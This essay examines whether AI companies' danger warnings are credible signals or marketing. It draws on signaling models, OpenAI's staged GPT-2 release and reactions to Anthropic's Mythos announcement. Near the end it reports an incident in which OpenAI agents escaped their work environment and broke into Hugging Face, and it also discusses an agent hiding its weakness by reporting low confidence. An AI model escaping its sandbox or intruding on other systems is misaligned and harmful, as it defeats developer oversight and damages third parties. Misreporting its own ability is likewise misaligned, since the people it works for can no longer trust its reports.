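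*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself. A competitor that expects to have a similar model in two months can soon run the same tests, and the sender knows it, whereas one that is two years behind has to take the sender's word. But the competitor two months behind also has the best chance of catching up, so the rivals most likely to believe a warning may also be the most tempted to accelerate because of it.

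### What OpenAI did after the Mythos announcement

Ding opens with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but the case doesn't fit Ding's model exactly. Anthropic published performance figures along with its warning, so OpenAI could see much of Mythos's progress directly instead of inferring it from the danger. Most of the evidence about specific flaws was also still secret, whereas in the model, the sender proves the danger when it warns.

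Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent some of its investors a note that week, arguing that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic. On April 14, OpenAI offered selected defenders a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, and said it was expanding its access program to thousands of people. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this in effect a direct response to Anthropic.

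OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention Anthropic. It explains the program's expansion as preparation for OpenAI's own more capable models and dates the program to February, two months before the Mythos announcement. A company might not admit to following a competitor, so this doesn't settle its motive. Either way, the acceleration Ding has in mind is a faster push for more powerful AI, which is different from giving defenders more access.

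OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, just over two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Fortune (2026) noted that this was only six weeks after GPT-5.4 and took the speed as a sign of fierce competition. But two weeks is very little time to build a model, and OpenAI already had new ones on the way. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had recently described a large new base model code-named Spud. OpenAI could still have brought a release forward by a few weeks, but the public record doesn't show its schedule before April 7, so we can't tell whether it did.

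There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts quickly to news of other people's progress. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumors on September 1, 2026, that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. It launched its own attempt that day, and about 88 hours later its AI agents had solved one of them.

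The news in this case was a rumor about mathematics and involved no danger. OpenAI says it was also inspired by the sudden improvement in its own model. The rumor turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI believed the two had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI contacted them and learned that they had solved a related problem about a simpler set of equations.

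## Audiences that no longer believe alarms

A danger warning becomes weaker evidence of a model's power if developers with weak models learn to imitate it. In the original example, 40% of strong developers and 5% of weak ones warned, and a warning raised a listener's estimate of the chance that a developer was strong from 20% to 67%. Suppose 30% of weak developers start to warn. Of 100 developers, eight strong ones and 24 weak ones now issue warnings, so a warning raises the estimate only to 8/32, or 25%, compared with 22% for a boast in the original example.

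The strong developers in this example warn as often as before, and their warnings may be just as true, but listeners have less reason to think that a warning comes from a strong developer.

Weak developers imitate warnings less when warnings cost them more. In the earlier example, a listener's certainty that a developer was strong was worth $10 million to the developer, and warnings were free, so weak developers warned as often as strong ones. If a warning costs weak developers $1 million, about 27% of them warn, and a listener who hears a warning estimates a chance of about 27% that the developer is strong. If it costs them $3 million, about 12% warn, and the listener's estimate rises to 45%.

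Developers can also switch to a new danger when people tire of the old one. Olson (2026) recalls in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that Sam Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023. She thinks that kind of doom has become passé, and that Altman and his peers now talk about AI as a destroyer of jobs. She thinks the strategy has worked brilliantly because fear is "the ultimate sales pitch". The change is consistent with the earlier warnings having lost their force, but executives may also talk about jobs because they think job losses are closer.

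### How the argument weakens as it spreads

Critics who argue that fear sells make warnings less persuasive. Suppose that people who haven't heard the argument assume that 5% of weak developers warn, while people who have heard it see warnings as puffery and assume 30%. A warning raises the first group's estimate of the chance that the model is powerful to 67%, and the second group's to 25%. If a fifth of the audience has heard the argument, the average estimate after a warning is 58%. If half have heard it, the average is 46%, and if nine in ten have, it is 29%.

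Warnings may have started with an advantage because companies with dangerous products used to play down the danger. AlgorithmWatch recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after scientists had linked smoking to disease, and decided to respond by asking for more research. It argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with potential future risks. People who had learned from the tobacco industry to distrust reassurance had no similar reason to doubt these warnings.

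Audiences' disbelief in warnings may partly correct itself. If warnings no longer impress anyone, a developer with a weak model has no reason to accept even a small disadvantage to issue one, so the developers who continue to warn are more likely to have a real danger to report. But audiences would have to notice that the weak developers had stopped, and people who have decided that every alarm is marketing may no longer be listening.

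### What one false alarm does to the next warning

Developers that warn once usually warn again, so listeners can judge a new warning by how the last one turned out. This gives developers a reason to be careful. Arghal and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Joel Sobel, which showed that a speaker who will meet the same listener repeatedly may be more honest in order to build credibility.

Suppose there are two kinds of developer, and each issues one warning a year. A careful developer's warnings turn out to be right 80% of the time and an alarmist developer's 30% of the time. A listener starts out 80% sure that a particular developer is careful. The table shows what happens if its warnings keep turning out to be wrong:

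| False alarms so far | Chance that the developer is careful | Chance that its next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 1 | 53% | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 9% | 34% |

A correct warning restores much of the trust lost to a false alarm. After one of each, the listener should be 75% sure that the developer is careful. But even a careful developer that issues three warnings has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm, so a company that wants to protect its reputation may keep quiet about dangers it isn't sure of.

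These figures apply only if listeners can tell which warnings were right, and they often can't when people acted on the warnings. If precautions prevent any visible harm after nine out of ten correct warnings, a year without harm follows 92% of a careful developer's warnings and 97% of an alarmist's. A listener who sees nothing happen should then lower their estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 80% to 79%. A listener who counts every quiet year as a false alarm will lower it to 53%, which is unfair to a careful developer. But the first listener will take a very long time to recognize an alarmist.

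Arghal and colleagues studied a delegation model in which the user learns whether the agent would succeed at a task only if she hands it over. An agent that expects to fail can therefore hide its weakness by reporting low confidence. Withholding an AI model similarly hides what would have happened if it had been released.

Warnings about future models are even harder to judge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later ones months in advance. It contrasts their employees with an average manager, who uses AI mostly to search and write better emails. If that manager judges a warning about next year's model by the chatbot she uses today, she will think the warning is false. But if a developer always says the danger lies in the next model, no one can ever prove it wrong.

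A warning can also mislead by what it omits. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a frightening story about GPT-4 that Yuval Noah Harari and others have repeated. The story came from the model's system card, where OpenAI left out the prompts and human interventions that helped produce the behavior. System cards resemble the side-effect lists required in drug advertisements, but companies publish them voluntarily. The article suggests that OpenAI made its product sound scarier than it was because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Readers who later learn about the missing details have reason to doubt the next system card, even if it is complete.

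### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

The best-known early warning by a developer about its own model came on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI described its text generator GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening passage, often coherently for a page or more. The company said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as writing misleading news, impersonating others, or automating spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not its training data or code.

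OpenAI was more tentative than many people remember. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also listed some of the model's failures, such as writing about fires burning under water. OpenAI never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but headlines soon did, including the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019).

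The announcement also contained plenty of boasting. OpenAI reported record scores on several standard tests, including 70.7% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, where the previous record was 63.7%. It said the model's writing was of "unprecedented quality" and invited readers to apply for jobs. The announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, but we can't tell how much was due to the warning and how much to the boasting.

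Many researchers were unimpressed by OpenAI's claims. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that critics called them overblown or disingenuous. Some suspected a publicity stunt because the company had given selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration.

In May, OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release, in which it published larger and larger versions. The size of a model is the number of its parameters, the values that it learns in training:

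| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between GPT-2 releases left time to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI also let outside partners examine the full model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would.

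By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Most were as cautious as OpenAI, but two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy. They argued in Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to build, yet they had built one with no experience of language modeling and about $50,000 worth of computing. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by such models, so withholding them hindered detection.

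Because OpenAI never published its training data, graduate students at Brown University had to assemble their own. Brown's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that their dataset became the most downloaded of 20,000 on Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5 (Synced, 2019). OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size version already public. Other partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know about every threat.

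### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

What OpenAI said about the model's ability was accurate. The students' copy performed about as well as the original on most of the same tests, so OpenAI had not been bluffing. But GPT-2 did not put the company far ahead for long, since two beginners could match it within about six months. (They did have the advantage of knowing that the method worked.)

The fear of misuse looks weaker. The students' copy was available to anyone by the end of August, more than two months before the full release, and no strong evidence of misuse appeared in that time. This weakens the argument that nothing happened because OpenAI had withheld the model, and it suggests that the immediate danger was small. But two months isn't long, and someone who used the copy to write spam would have had no reason to report it.

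OpenAI later more or less agreed with its critics. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, it described its approach to GPT-2 as treating a system with "outsized caution relative to [its] apparent power". It said it had once expected AI to change the world in a sudden leap, and that all it could do in that case was practice for the leap. It now expected gradual progress, with developers learning from each model how to make the next one safe.

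Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving the company, objected to this account. He wrote on X that the decision had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as it now recommends, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. According to Nolan, Brundage worried that the company was now treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

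Another defense is that GPT-2 was a rehearsal for stronger models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that AI researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and had to create some if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

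Practicing safety procedures on a harmless model is a good reason for the staged release, but it undercuts the warning as a sign of power. If a company says that it is practicing, people should conclude little about how strong the model is. If it doesn't, and they later find out that the danger was small, they will count the rehearsal as a false alarm. OpenAI did call the decision an experiment in 2019, but that did not make the headlines.

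The episode also bears on Anthropic's reputation, although Anthropic did not yet exist. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, was one of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's February 2019 announcement. Someone who regards GPT-2 as a false alarm might have held it against him when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. But the GPT-2 episode is very little evidence about Mythos itself, which outside testers were able to examine.

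### How audiences divided in 2026

Two months after the Mythos announcement, Brennan (2026) reported one of the bluntest rejections in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*. Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin dismissed Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could escape human control, and Irish experts questioned the evidence behind it.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He accepts for the sake of argument that they are worried, but objects to how they behave. He imagines Ford publishing a slick report about its fear that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. Customers would expect Ford to repair the trucks or stop selling them. The comparison is a fair challenge to a company that keeps selling a model it calls dangerous.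 It fits less well when the danger comes from a race, because Ford could make its own trucks safe by recalling them, but a pause by one AI developer would not make its rivals' models any safer.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and an influential critic of the AI industry, instead questioned whether AI companies want regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him saying that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI wants regulation, but not that its models are powerful, since a company with something to hide might also oppose audits.

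Axios itself took the warnings more seriously. It noted that they came from the people with the clearest view of how fast AI was advancing and "the strongest incentives to keep the race going." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just written that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

Many politicians also believed the alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, despite years of complaints about fear-based marketing. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and previously one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

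Others accepted that AI was powerful but took that as a reason to keep developing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters." A warning can evidently convince people that AI is powerful without making them more cautious.

These examples don't show how common each view is among the public. The polls that Gioino cites found widespread distrust of AI, but someone who distrusts AI companies may think they are exaggerating the danger or hiding it. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether companies overstate, understate or accurately describe how dangerous their models are. They could also ask how powerful people think the models are, because someone may believe that a company is exaggerating the danger and still be impressed by its model.

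### When a true warning sounds like marketing

Dismissing every warning protects listeners from false ones but also makes them ignore true ones. In August 2026, two months after Birhane's criticism, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI then paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. The incident shows that AI agents can escape their developer's control, at least temporarily, so anyone who had taken the charge that warnings are marketing as proof that they couldn't was mistaken. It involved another company's models, however, and doesn't show that Birhane was wrong about Anthropic's motives.

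People can avoid this error by deciding whether to guard against a danger separately from whether the warning is good evidence of a model's power. Suppose a hospital can protect itself from a new kind of cyberattack for $100,000, and an attack would cost it $5 million. The protection is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 2% ($100,000 / $5 million). If a hospital manager thinks a developer's warning has only a 10% chance of being true, but that an attack would follow if it were, she should still buy the protection, even though the warning hasn't convinced her that the model is powerful.

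In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns of serious trouble if people conclude only that OpenAI "looked silly" when it withheld GPT-2, without understanding exactly why that decision was a mistake. His concern seems right. If the mistake was to overestimate how much GPT-2 could help a criminal, the remedy is better testing. A developer that learned only to avoid embarrassment would wait for proof of harm before warning anyone, and by then the warning might be too late.

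A sincere developer can make its warnings easier to believe by naming the model, the harm and the period in which it expects the harm, so that others can later check whether it was right. If a warning is only a rehearsal for a stronger model, the developer can say so prominently. It can also publish record scores and job advertisements on a different day, and issue a correction when a danger turns out to be smaller than it thought. None of this would convince somebody who is sure that all warnings are marketing, but it would help people who still judge a developer by whether its warnings prove accurate.

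Actions may persuade more people than words. On November 30, 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for limits on AI. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared Altman's statement to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* and added, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Altman had written that it was imperative to continue building smarter AI. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

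The delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay, because a company racing its rivals gives up something by waiting. But outsiders can't easily check when a company would otherwise have started training, and a shortage of computing power or an unfinished data center could cause the same delay. Anthropic could make the delay more convincing by letting an independent auditor confirm that the computers were ready in November.
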